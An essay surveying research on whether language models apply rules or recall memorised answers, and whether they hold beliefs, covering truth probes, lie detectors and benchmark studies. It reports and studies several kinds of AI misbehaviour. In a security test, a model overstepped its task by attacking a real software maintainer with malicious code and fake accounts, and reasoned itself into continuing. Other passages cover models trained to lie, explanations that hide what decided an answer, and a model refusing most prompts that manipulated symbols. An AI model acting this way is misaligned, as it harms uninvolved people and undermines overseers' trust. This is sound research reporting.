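A model might fail because it missed the new conditions in the prompt. To check, Wu and colleagues also asked easy questions that depended on those conditions. GPT-4 always correctly identified which way each direction pointed on the turned compass, but it rarely placed all three objects correctly. In base 9, it correctly gave the next number 90% of the time.

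But GPT-4 was doing more than reciting, because guessing would almost never produce a correct base-9 sum. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, its score in base 9 rose to 88%. It also did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11. It seems to have had a method that worked better in bases that were more common in its training text. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting "can co-exist in a continuum".

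The researchers didn't test people, who would probably also be slower and less accurate in base 9. They guess that people would manage given enough time.

Nobody seems to have repeated the full set of tasks on the models of 2026, but similar tests exist. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026), GPT-5.2 predicted with 99% accuracy what programs do, but its score fell by almost 20 points when the researchers altered the task. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) disguised competition maths problems in 13 ways, for instance by writing the text in a snaking line. GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, though Gemini scored 99% when the line snaked horizontally and 65% when it snaked vertically. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, largely because it refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols, so this drop is a poor measure of its maths ability.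 The disguises change how a problem looks but not the rule needed to solve it, so they are a weaker test than arithmetic in base 9.

### School problems with new numbers

GSM8K is a popular collection of math word problems for schoolchildren, and many models have probably seen some of its questions in training. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of these problems into templates and made 50 versions of each, changing the names and numbers but not the steps to the answer. The 25 models they tested generally did worse on the new versions than on the originals, especially when the numbers changed. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as a sign that language models can't reason logically and instead imitate solutions from their training data.

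That conclusion is too strong. GPT-4o's drop was negligible, and a score on 100 questions is a noisy measurement. If a model gets 80% of such questions right in the long run, the standard error of its score is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04,

so it could easily score 84% on one set and 76% on another. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, tested 20 of the models again and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which was enough to explain half of those eight cases.

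Mirzadeh and colleagues had a more worrying result, which the re-analysis doesn't cover. When they added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer, scores fell by as much as 65%. For example, if a problem asks how many kiwis someone picked, they might add that five of the kiwis were small, and a model might then subtract five. The models seem to have learned that every number in a school problem has a use.

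Children learn this too. In a well-known French experiment from around 1980, most of the young pupils who heard that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats were willing to calculate the captain's age. Newer models seem much harder to distract. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) added distracting text to the same 100 problems, and performance collapsed only for GPT-4o mini, not for the more recent o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash.

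### Facts learned in one direction

If the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne, then Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. This may be the simplest rule of inference, but *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that language models didn't apply it to what they learned in training.

"The Reversal Curse" trained GPT-3 on facts about invented people, which couldn't have been in its earlier training data, using 30 paraphrases of each fact. When the description came before the name in training, GPT-3 could give the name for a description 96.7% of the time, but the description for a name only 0.1% of the time. When the name came first, GPT-3 was no more likely to give the correct name for a description than a random one. Using a larger dataset or other models didn't help.

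Models that can recall a fact in one direction often can't recall it in the other, and the way they learn explains this quite well. Training on "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" raises the probability of her name after his, but it doesn't train the model to predict his name after hers. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 about the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it could name a parent 79% of the time. When they gave it the names of those parents, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time.

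GPT-4 could easily reverse a fact that was in the prompt, so in that sense it had the rule. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) separated the two possible causes of the failure in a controlled experiment, and also attributed it to the order of words in the training text rather than an inability to understand inverse relations. So a model can have a general rule that works on text in the prompt and still store its facts in a form that the rule doesn't work on.

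Recent models still have this problem. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. The models did worse on questions that reversed the order of the original text, but not when they could choose the answer from a list. So they had stored the facts but had trouble retrieving them, much as people do when a name is on the tip of their tongue. The strongest models, including GPT-5, could supply 95–98% of the facts when given the original text that led up to them, yet they couldn't recall 25–33% without thinking first.

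Even if a model answers correctly in both directions, it may not store the fact as a single unit. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied training methods that reduce the reversal problem and found little sign of a single representation that works both ways. The models seemed to store two separate entries, one for each direction.

### Correct definitions and wrong examples

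Teachers often check whether a student understands a concept by asking for a definition. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that this works because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. For instance, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out every misunderstanding a person is likely to have.

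Let f* be the correct interpretation of a concept, which sorts every possible example into right or wrong, and let F be the set of interpretations that people actually have. A set of questions S is a good exam for people if, for every f in F,

f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S implies f = f*.

A language model may misunderstand a concept in a way that no person would. It could then correctly answer every question on a test that would expose any human misunderstanding, and still have the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages of Russian legend. In one of their examples, GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, completes a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme, and then correctly says that the word doesn't fit the scheme.

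"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether seven models could define and use 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The tests of use covered only concepts a model had defined correctly. The models failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example that met certain constraints, with rates from 23% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 62% for Qwen2-VL. They also failed 40% of the time when asked to edit something so that it became, or stopped being, an example. When asked to recognise examples, they were wrong about 28% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper reports this as 0.55, on a scale where guessing scores 1.

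In another test, the models produced an example or a counterexample of a concept and then judged it in a separate conversation. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 were much more consistent with themselves than GPT-4o. On a scale where 0 means perfect agreement and 1 is no better than chance, they scored 0.03 and 0.04, while GPT-4o scored 0.64. But R1 also failed 52% of the editing tasks, so a model can be consistent and still often be wrong.

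The main weakness of this study is that no people took the test. Mancoridis and colleagues show some mistakes that a person who understood the concept surely wouldn't make. But one of their tasks was to decide whether Reddit posts showed psychological biases, and many students who can define the sunk cost fallacy would get some of those wrong. The researchers partly answer this by also requiring several correct classifications before they credit a model with a concept, and the later answers were still only modestly better. I am convinced by the narrower conclusion that a correct definition was poor evidence that these models could use a concept. All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the error rates may be quite different for the models of late 2026.

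### Puzzles that keep growing

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The same simple method works for any number of discs. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tests whether models can keep applying such methods as puzzles get larger, comparing reasoning models with similar models that answer directly. The models that answer directly did as well or better on small puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and the accuracy of both fell to zero beyond a certain size. The researchers interpreted this as a fundamental limit.

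*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects that the experiment counted limits on how much models can write as failures of reasoning, and that some of the puzzles had no solution. It also argues that the length of a solution is a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is. According to the paper's human co-author, Claude Opus wrote most of it.

The number of moves for n discs is 2ⁿ − 1, which is 1,023 for 10 discs and 32,767 for 15. Suppose a model knows the method perfectly but makes a slip once in every 1,000 moves. Its chance of finishing without a mistake is

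0.999¹⁰²³ ≈ 0.36

for 10 discs, about 0.02 for 12 discs, and practically zero for 15. So a collapse to zero is also what we should expect from a system that has the rule and carries it out slightly unreliably. It would be fairer to accept a short program that prints the moves, since writing one requires the rule and very little stamina. A chatbot that can run code could then solve the large puzzles too.

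The collapse shows that these models couldn't follow a simple procedure as reliably as an ordinary computer program. That matters to anyone using them for long tasks, but we can't tell from the collapse whether the models had learned the rule.

### People also reason worse about strange content

Psychologists have long known that people handle the same logic better in some settings than in others. In a famous task, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and people must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule "if a card has a vowel, it has an even number on the back". Most people choose A, often with 4, but the right answer is A and 7, because only a card with a vowel and an odd number would break the rule. If the rule is instead that beer drinkers must be over 18, and the cards show beer, cola, 25 and 16, most people correctly check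 the beer and the 16-year-old.

In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) gave this task and two others to people and language models. Both reasoned more accurately when the content of a problem supported the logic. GPT-4's drop from 99% to 83% on arguments with false premises looks like the same effect, and Wu and colleagues found that all four of their models tended to do better when more of the premises were true.

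A drop like this doesn't prove that a system has no grasp of logic, because people show similar drops. But it's hard to think of a human counterpart to GPT-4's fall from 98% to 9% on the turned compass, since a person who knows that north now points down could work out the positions slowly on paper.

### Whether the written steps do the work

Reasoning models write out their steps, much as a person works on paper. If those steps produce the answer, we can see the rule being applied. But the steps might instead describe a method the model didn't use, as when Claude claimed to have carried the 1.

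Writing out reasoning often helps models answer correctly, but not always. Calderon and colleagues compared the same models with and without thinking, and found that thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts the models had stored but couldn't recall directly. Step-by-step prompts raised GPT-4's score in base 9 from 23% to 39%, but lowered it in base 8 from 82% to 60%.

A model's written explanation can also leave out what decided its answer. Turpin and colleagues showed this in 2023 by giving models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible explanations that didn't mention the pattern.

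It is harder for a model to give an explanation unrelated to how it got its answer when the problem requires a long calculation. Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, so the model has to do a long calculation in written steps or with a program it runs. If the final number is the program's output, the program shows how the answer was produced. Research calculations are therefore more informative than multiple-choice questions about how a model reaches its answers.

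### Research calculations with something changed

For *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues collected 50 unpublished problems from experts in theoretical physics. Many were calculations from recent papers, changed so that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. These problems apply the altered-task test at a much more advanced level.

One problem is based on a paper about black holes in a five-dimensional spacetime. The problem changes this to four dimensions, so the solver has to adapt the equations, write a program to solve them and handle some awkward points carefully. An author of the original paper needed about a day to solve it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems when it could search the web and 46 when it couldn't. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved 46 either way.

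Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 made the mistake that such a test is meant to reveal: they used the five-dimensional formulas in the four-dimensional problem. Opus 5.5 made a similar mistake on a different problem, where it used the starting data from a published paper instead of the data given in the question. It got this right without web access, when it couldn't look at the paper.

Memory also contributed to the good results. Many of the problems need detailed formulas from the literature, and the models did nearly as well without looking them up. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised large parts of that literature, and they can't rule out that some answers leaked, because some of the experts had used AI tools on their own problems. But a leak can't explain the cases in which Astra gave the right answer and the expert found an error in their own solution.

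So Astra seems to recall a formula and then adapt it correctly to a new case. Physicists do much the same, but they look up more of the formulas. But all 50 problems could be solved with known techniques, and Chandra and colleagues point out that AI agents have not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics on their own. In their experience, agents are bad at choosing good problems and at switching to a better one when they get stuck.

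### Proofs that were in no training data

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points at which a certain function equals zero, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) describes the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The organisations behind Lean and its main library of mathematics declared "full confidence" in the proof the day after the announcement, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026).

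Less than two weeks later, Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem. If we spin a globe, every point on its axis stays on the axis, and every point in the plane of the equator stays in that plane. The axis and the plane are *invariant subspaces* of the rotation. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether every well-behaved operation of this kind on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space has an invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space. Claude constructed an operation that has none. Antipov (2026) notes in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* that the paper is only five pages long. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) ran the formal proof through three independent checkers, which all accepted it, and confirmed that the formal statement matches the original problem.

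No model can have memorised these proofs, because nobody had written them. A model could have assembled them from steps it remembered, as mathematicians do, but the hard part is finding steps that lead to this particular result. Picking likely-looking steps without regard to what they establish would almost never produce a long valid argument.

The proofs are less informative about how reliably Claude reasons. A proof checker rejects bad steps, so a model can fail many times before it succeeds, and companies have little reason to publish the problems their models couldn't solve. We also don't know exactly how much of the Riemann proof was Alpöge's work, though *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him saying "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The invariant subspace result is clearer evidence, because Anthropic credits the argument to the model and says its researchers read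 and confirmed it and improved the presentation.

### Do the models understand their proofs?

Mathematicians have mostly discussed whether *people* understand these proofs. The written form of the Riemann proof is about 60,000 pages long, and McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further, arguing that a real proof has to be intelligible and give people insight, and that the AI proofs don't meet this standard. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, wants his field to give less credit for being the first to prove something and more for digesting proofs. Yates, however, expects people to look back on the Riemann proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken them in perhaps the most difficult kind of thinking.

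None of this shows whether Claude understands what it proved. A system might understand why its proof works even if people can't read the proof, or it might find a readable proof and be able to do little else with it.

The older failures don't settle the question either. A system can prove a new theorem, which takes more than memory, and still give a wrong answer in base 9, which shows that its method isn't fully general. Opus 5.5, for example, solved 46 research problems but copied the wrong starting data in another. Memorised answers are quick and usually right, so training puts no pressure on a model to drop them once it has also learned a rule. Whether the model then uses the rule or the memorised answer may depend on how familiar the problem looks, how long the model works on it and whether anything checks the result.

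To test whether a doctoral student understands a proof, a mathematician would ask what happens to it when an assumption changes. The invariant subspace paper is short enough to try this with Claude. In a complex space with finitely many dimensions (at least two), every such operation does have an invariant subspace, so Claude's construction must fail there. If Claude could say which step fails and why, and do the same for variations nobody has written about, it would be hard to argue that it had only combined remembered steps.

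## Whether a model believes what it says

If Claude could explain why its construction fails in finitely many dimensions, most mathematicians would say that it knew why its proof works. But on most accounts of knowledge, knowing something requires believing it. A possible exception is a nervous student who gets every date right but thinks he is guessing. Anyone who says that chatbots know things therefore has to identify something in them that functions as belief.

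We usually judge what people believe from what they say and do. Economists can also pay people to reveal how strongly they believe something. Under one such rule, someone who gives an event a probability of x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it happens and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't. The expected payment is highest for an honest answer. A person who thinks rain is 70% likely can expect 79 cents for saying 0.7, but only 70 cents for claiming to be certain of rain. As Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, a language model can't receive the money and may not want it. They propose looking for beliefs inside the model instead, where researchers can read and change every number.

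### Four conditions for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal mark that a model uses to tell true sentences from false ones. They count such a mark as belief-like to the extent that it meets four conditions, which the table illustrates with one fact.

| Condition | What it requires | Example: "Vienna is the capital of Austria" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The mark is right about most things the model should know | This sentence is marked true, and "Graz is the capital of Austria" false |
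| Coherence | The marks respect logic and meaning | "Austria's capital is Vienna" has the same mark, and "Vienna is not the capital of Austria" the opposite one |
| Uniformity | One way of reading the mark works for all subjects | A probe trained on capitals also works for the melting points of metals |
| Use | The model relies on the mark when it decides what to write | If researchers switch the mark to "false", the model sends a visitor to Austria's parliament to the wrong city |

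Accuracy isn't enough, because researchers can test it only on settled facts, which have other things in common besides being true. For instance, they are easy to check online, and most people in the West accept them. A mark that tracked either of these properties instead of truth would also pass the test. Requiring coherence doesn't solve this problem, since the sentences that are true in the Sherlock Holmes stories are also largely consistent with one another.

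Use is the hardest condition to test, because how a model uses a belief depends on its goal. If its goal were to send the visitor to the wrong city, switching the mark might make it name Vienna.

Herrmann and Levinstein require a model to be accurate only on easy questions, much as someone learning an unknown language starts by assuming that its speakers can tell when it is raining. Even this may seem unfair to a model that learned from bad sources, since people can have false beliefs for good reasons. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that it is much harder to test whether a belief is reasonable than whether it is true, and that true beliefs are what would explain a model's success.

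Uniformity is the easiest condition to do without. People may well store faces and multiplication tables in different ways, and nobody concludes that they lack beliefs about either. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model could track the truth differently in different subjects and still have beliefs in some sense. They want uniformity mainly because it would let researchers read a model's beliefs on subjects where nobody knows the answer.

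### The search for an inner mark of truth

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell claimed that a model's internal activity can reveal whether a statement is true. They trained a probe, a small neural network, on that activity as the model processed true and false statements about five subjects, such as animals and inventions, and then tested it on a sixth. According to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), the probe was right 71% of the time, compared with 53% for asking the model directly.

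The title of Azaria and Mitchell's paper suggests that the model knew the truth and said something else. But Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, found that many such gaps between the probes' results and the model's answers arose because the probes were better calibrated on answers the model was unsure of.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find the mark without telling the probe which statements are true. They answered each question both "yes" and "no" and looked for a direction in the model's activity that treats the two answers as opposites. If the probe gives them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, training minimises

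[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to about 1. The second stops the probe from giving every answer 0.5. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. This method trains the probe to meet the coherence condition, so it has the same weakness as that condition. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that the probe could instead learn the opinion of a character mentioned in the text.

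The simplest test of both methods is to add the word "not". Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probe for a larger model, Meta's LLaMA 30b. It classified 81–83% of scientific statements correctly, depending on the layer. On negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", its accuracy fell to 37–41%, worse than guessing. A probe that ignored "not" would have scored about 18%, because it would give each negated statement the same answer as the original and be right only where it had been wrong before. So the probe responded to "not", but far too weakly. Training it on the original statements and on negated statements about companies raised the 37–41% to only 53–60%.

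### A direction for truth

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used simpler and less ambiguous sentences, such as "The city of Paris is in France". For each set, they averaged the activity for the true sentences and for the false ones, and took the difference:

truth direction = average for true − average for false.

In the larger Llama 2 models, true and false sentences formed clearly separate groups. The separation reflected more than how likely the sentences were to appear in text. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model gave "France" a higher probability than any other country, although that makes the sentence false. Marks and Tegmark could also make a model treat false statements as true, and true ones as false, by changing its activity along the direction that separates the groups. This is evidence that the model uses the distinction, at least when its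 task is to label statements.

The results on coherence were more mixed. In the 13-billion-weight model, sentences of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" had opposite truth directions, while in the 70-billion-weight model they shared one. The truth directions for statements about cities and for the negations of those statements were roughly at right angles in some layers but aligned in later ones. Marks and Tegmark suggest that small models represent surface features of a sentence and larger models represent more abstract properties, perhaps including truth.

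Bürger and colleagues (2024), in *Truth is universal*, explained the trouble with "not" by finding two directions instead of one. Let t be +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let n be +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. In their account, the model's activity is roughly

average + t·G + t·n·P,

where G is a general truth direction and P is a direction that reverses when the sentence is negated. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences learns the direction G + P. For negated sentences, the truth lies along G − P, and the product of the two directions is

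(G + P)·(G − P) = |G|² − |P|².

If G and P have the same length, this is zero and the directions are at right angles, as Marks and Tegmark observed. If P is longer, the probe does worse than guessing, as Levinstein and Herrmann observed. A classifier that separated the two directions correctly classified 94% of simple statements and detected 95% of more complex lies.

### Models that play a part or learn to lie

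Later probes have generalised better in some ways. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found more consistent truth directions in more capable models, and probes trained on simple statements also worked on logical combinations of statements and on answers to questions. But *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that true and false statements became harder to separate as their wording became less like the training text. This is a failure of coherence, because a belief about Vienna shouldn't depend on a sentence's wording.

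A chatbot can also play someone whose beliefs are false. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, collected 8,916 answers from three models playing characters such as conspiracy theorists, and tested eight earlier probes on them. Many of the probes failed, especially when they had to separate right answers from wrong ones given by the same character. A probe can seem to detect falsehood when it only detects that a conspiracy theorist is speaking, and comparing answers from the same character rules this out. If a probe's output matches the character's beliefs instead of the facts, the probe may be detecting what the character would accept as true. That would fit the view of Shanahan and colleagues that the character has beliefs and the model has none.

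Testing a lie detector properly requires a model that is known to believe the opposite of what it says. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 reasoning models to lie and used their written reasoning to check what they believed. Four detectors had worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the models to lie. On the 13 trained liars, the three detectors that used the models' internal activity or token probabilities did much worse. The fourth, which judged the written reasoning, still averaged 82% across lies and honest answers, where guessing gives 50%. That score is partly due to Cooney selecting liars whose reasoning revealed what they believed. Cooney concludes that no current detector can support confident claims about a model's beliefs.

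Because of these failures, nobody can yet settle what a model believes by looking inside it. They don't show that models have no beliefs, since the methods used to detect beliefs may be faulty.

### Are chatbots bullshitting?

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for what people say to suit their purpose without caring whether it is true. Lying is different because a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue that chatbots produce bullshit in this sense, because developers built them to write convincing text rather than to convey truths. They object to calling a chatbot's false statements "hallucinations", since the word suggests that it normally perceives the world and sometimes misperceives it. In their view, the same process produces its true and false statements, without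 regard for truth in either case.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater distinguish two kinds of bullshit. Hard bullshit requires the speaker to try to mislead people about their aims, as when a politician feigns expertise. Soft bullshit requires only a lack of concern for truth. They are confident that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit, and think it produces the hard kind only if it has something like intentions.

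One reply is that post-training rewards accuracy. When a model learns from maths problems with checkable answers, convincing but wrong answers get no reward. A defender of the bullshit thesis could answer that the model still doesn't *care* about truth and only produces what training rewarded. But a thermometer doesn't care about truth either, and we don't call its readings bullshit, because its makers designed it to be accurate. The important question is whether the process that produces a statement depends on the statement's truth. Marks and Tegmark's experiments suggest that it can, even in models from 2023.

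The thesis that chatbots bullshit is more convincing on subjects where human raters can't check the answers. Training may then reward whatever sounds right, and producing answers on that basis is close to what Frankfurt meant by bullshit. The same chatbot could therefore bullshit about the life of an obscure poet while being sincere, as far as a machine can be, about arithmetic.

### What the user believes and what is true

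Suppose a user writes, "I believe that Graz is the capital of Austria. Do I believe that Graz is the capital of Austria?" The correct answer is yes, although the belief is false. Mirac Suzgun and colleagues asked 24 models questions like this in *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), as part of a set of 13,000 questions about belief, knowledge and truth.

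GPT-4o was right 98.2% of the time when the user's belief was true, but only 64.4% of the time when it was false. The accuracy of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 fell from over 90% for true beliefs to 14.4% for false ones. The newer models were right 95% of the time when a third person held the false belief, as in "James believes that …", compared with 62.6% when the user held it. Most of the models also did not consistently apply the rule that a person can know something only if it is true.

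The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that a creature can have beliefs only if it has the concept of belief, including the idea that a belief can be wrong. By that standard, these mistakes would count against the models having any beliefs. But few people would apply that standard to a dog or a one-year-old. The results for James also show that the newer models could usually separate what someone believes from what is true.

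More likely, post-training taught the models to correct users' mistakes, so they responded to the false claim instead of the question. People rarely ask what they themselves believe, but they often say "I believe" before a mistake they would want corrected. This is still a fault, because a chatbot acting as a therapist, for example, has to recognise what a patient believes before it can help. But insisting on the facts when nobody asked about them is nearly the opposite of indifference to truth.

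### Saying that an attack would do harm, and attacking

A chatbot that can use tools acts as well as speaks, so we can compare what it says with what it does. A striking conflict between the two arose in a security test in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but left the model connected to the internet. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attack caused no real harm. Mythos 5 had treated the maintainer as a made-up character in the exercise. It took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of the 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting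 incident* (2026).

To find out why, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident without internet access, using software that imitated the outside world. In long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. They took the summary from just before the attack, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person. They then either let the model continue its task or asked it about the situation.

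With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. But even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run. Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also often attacked in situations where they said that doing so would harm a real person. This result depends partly on what the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, including Mythos 5, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

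One explanation is that Mythos 5 had no belief about the harm until someone asked. Most people have never considered whether a piano weighs more than a teaspoon, but they would immediately say that it does. Similarly, the question could have produced a judgement that the model never made during the task. The models' reasoning gives this some support, since they considered harm to real people in only 11–57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. But the added information was explicit, so the model had little left to work out.

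Another possibility is that Mythos 5 had the belief but didn't use it. Järviniemi and colleagues also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, and attacks fell to three in 25 runs. The three remaining attacks are alarming, but the drop shows that the summary could control what the model did. An order usually stopped the attack, even though facts about who would be hurt did not.

Mythos 5 may have believed that a real person would be harmed and given this too little weight, since actions depend on aims as well as beliefs. But a model that didn't mind harming people would have no need to argue that they weren't real, and Mythos 5 did this often. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it gave bad reasons more often than any other model tested. In most of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was a planted character,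 although many human programmers keep such a file. It also argued that a proper exercise would never depend on attacking a stranger, so the maintainer couldn't be one. All the clearly invalid reasons supported the conclusion that the maintainer wasn't real, which let it continue.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", and suspect that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion helps them finish a task. The best evidence comes from asking Mythos 5 about the maintainer after each step of the replay. As the task went on, it said more often that he was simulated, though nothing it had seen supported this. So the model seems to have formed the right belief easily when asked at the start, then lost it when that belief made the task harder to finish.

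That diagnosis is tentative because it relies on the model's answers and written reasoning, either of which could misdescribe what led to the attack. The maintainer in the replay was also simulated, so a model that said the maintainer was simulated was right. But Järviniemi and colleagues don't think this explains their main findings, and the maintainer in the original incident was real.

### Belief, or something like it

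The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel discusses people who sincerely say one thing but regularly act as if they believed another, such as someone who professes that all races are equally intelligent but is always surprised by a clever remark from a Black student. He thinks there is no simple answer to whether such a person believes what they say. There may be no simple answer for Mythos 5 either. This complicates Cappelen and Dever's method of inferring a chatbot's beliefs from its answers, because Mythos 5's actions are equally good evidence of what it believes, and they conflict with its answers.

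In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein distinguish between representing the world and having beliefs about it. According to Millière and Buckner's summary, they see strong reasons to think that language models have internal states that represent things. They are less sure that these states are beliefs in the everyday sense, which combine with desires to produce action, because a model's answers can change so much with the prompt. They were writing before chatbots did much besides talk, but the replayed attack seems to support their caution, since a person who believed that the maintainer was real wouldn't normally need reminding halfway through the job.

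The instability varies from fact to fact, though. A capable chatbot will name Vienna as Austria's capital however the question is worded, with few exceptions, book a train there for a visitor who wants to see the capital, and correct a user who says the capital is Graz. For facts like this, attributing a belief to the model predicts its behavior about as well as it would for a person. The prediction is much less reliable when acting on the belief would stop the model from finishing its task.

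David Chalmers thinks researchers can make progress without deciding whether AI systems really have beliefs. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposes looking for "generalized propositional attitudes", states that function in some ways like beliefs and desires but needn't share all the features of human ones. An ideal tool would log what a system takes to be true, how confident it is and what it is trying to achieve.

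Such a log of the replayed attack could distinguish between the explanations. If "the maintainer is a real person" never appeared in it, the model lacked that belief. If the belief stayed in the log at high confidence while the model attacked, it had too little control over the model's actions. If the model's confidence in it fell as the task went on, motivated reasoning would be the better explanation. But to produce that log, researchers would need a way to read a model's beliefs that still works when the model has learned to deceive, and the detectors Cooney tested aren't reliable enough.

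## How to test what a model knows

Nobody can yet reliably read a model's beliefs from its internal activity, so testing what it knows mostly means asking it questions. A simple quiz can mislead because the model may guess well, recall a fact only when the question has a certain form, have seen the test before, or look up the answers. Researchers have a check for each of these problems, and a careful test combines these checks.

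### Step 1: Ask short questions with one right answer

The basic test uses questions with a single short answer that won't change. The model answers without searching the web, and a grader marks each answer as right, wrong or not attempted. OpenAI's SimpleQA (2024) has 4,326 such questions, chosen partly because GPT-4 had got them wrong. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found that some of SimpleQA's official answers were wrong, some topics dominated and some questions nearly repeated others, so they cut the test to 1,000 better questions. The best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 55.6 out of 100 on this shorter version.

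The company Artificial Analysis publishes regular results for a harder test, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and they are meant to be hard enough that only an expert would know the answers. For one question, the model must give the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, and the grader, another language model, marks 25 as partially correct and 28.0 as wrong. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

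Only three of the 36 models tested on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* in 2025 scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8, and no model got more than 39% of the questions right. On the leaderboard for the current version, v1.1, Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% right and scores 67. The new version leaves out questions that most models could already answer, so the test hasn't become easier.

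The percentages depend heavily on which questions the makers chose. A model that fails most expert questions may still know nearly every capital city. The test itself can also be flawed. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a valid answer may be marked wrong because the answer key leaves it out, and Artificial Analysis (2026) had to revise ambiguous and erroneous questions for the new version.

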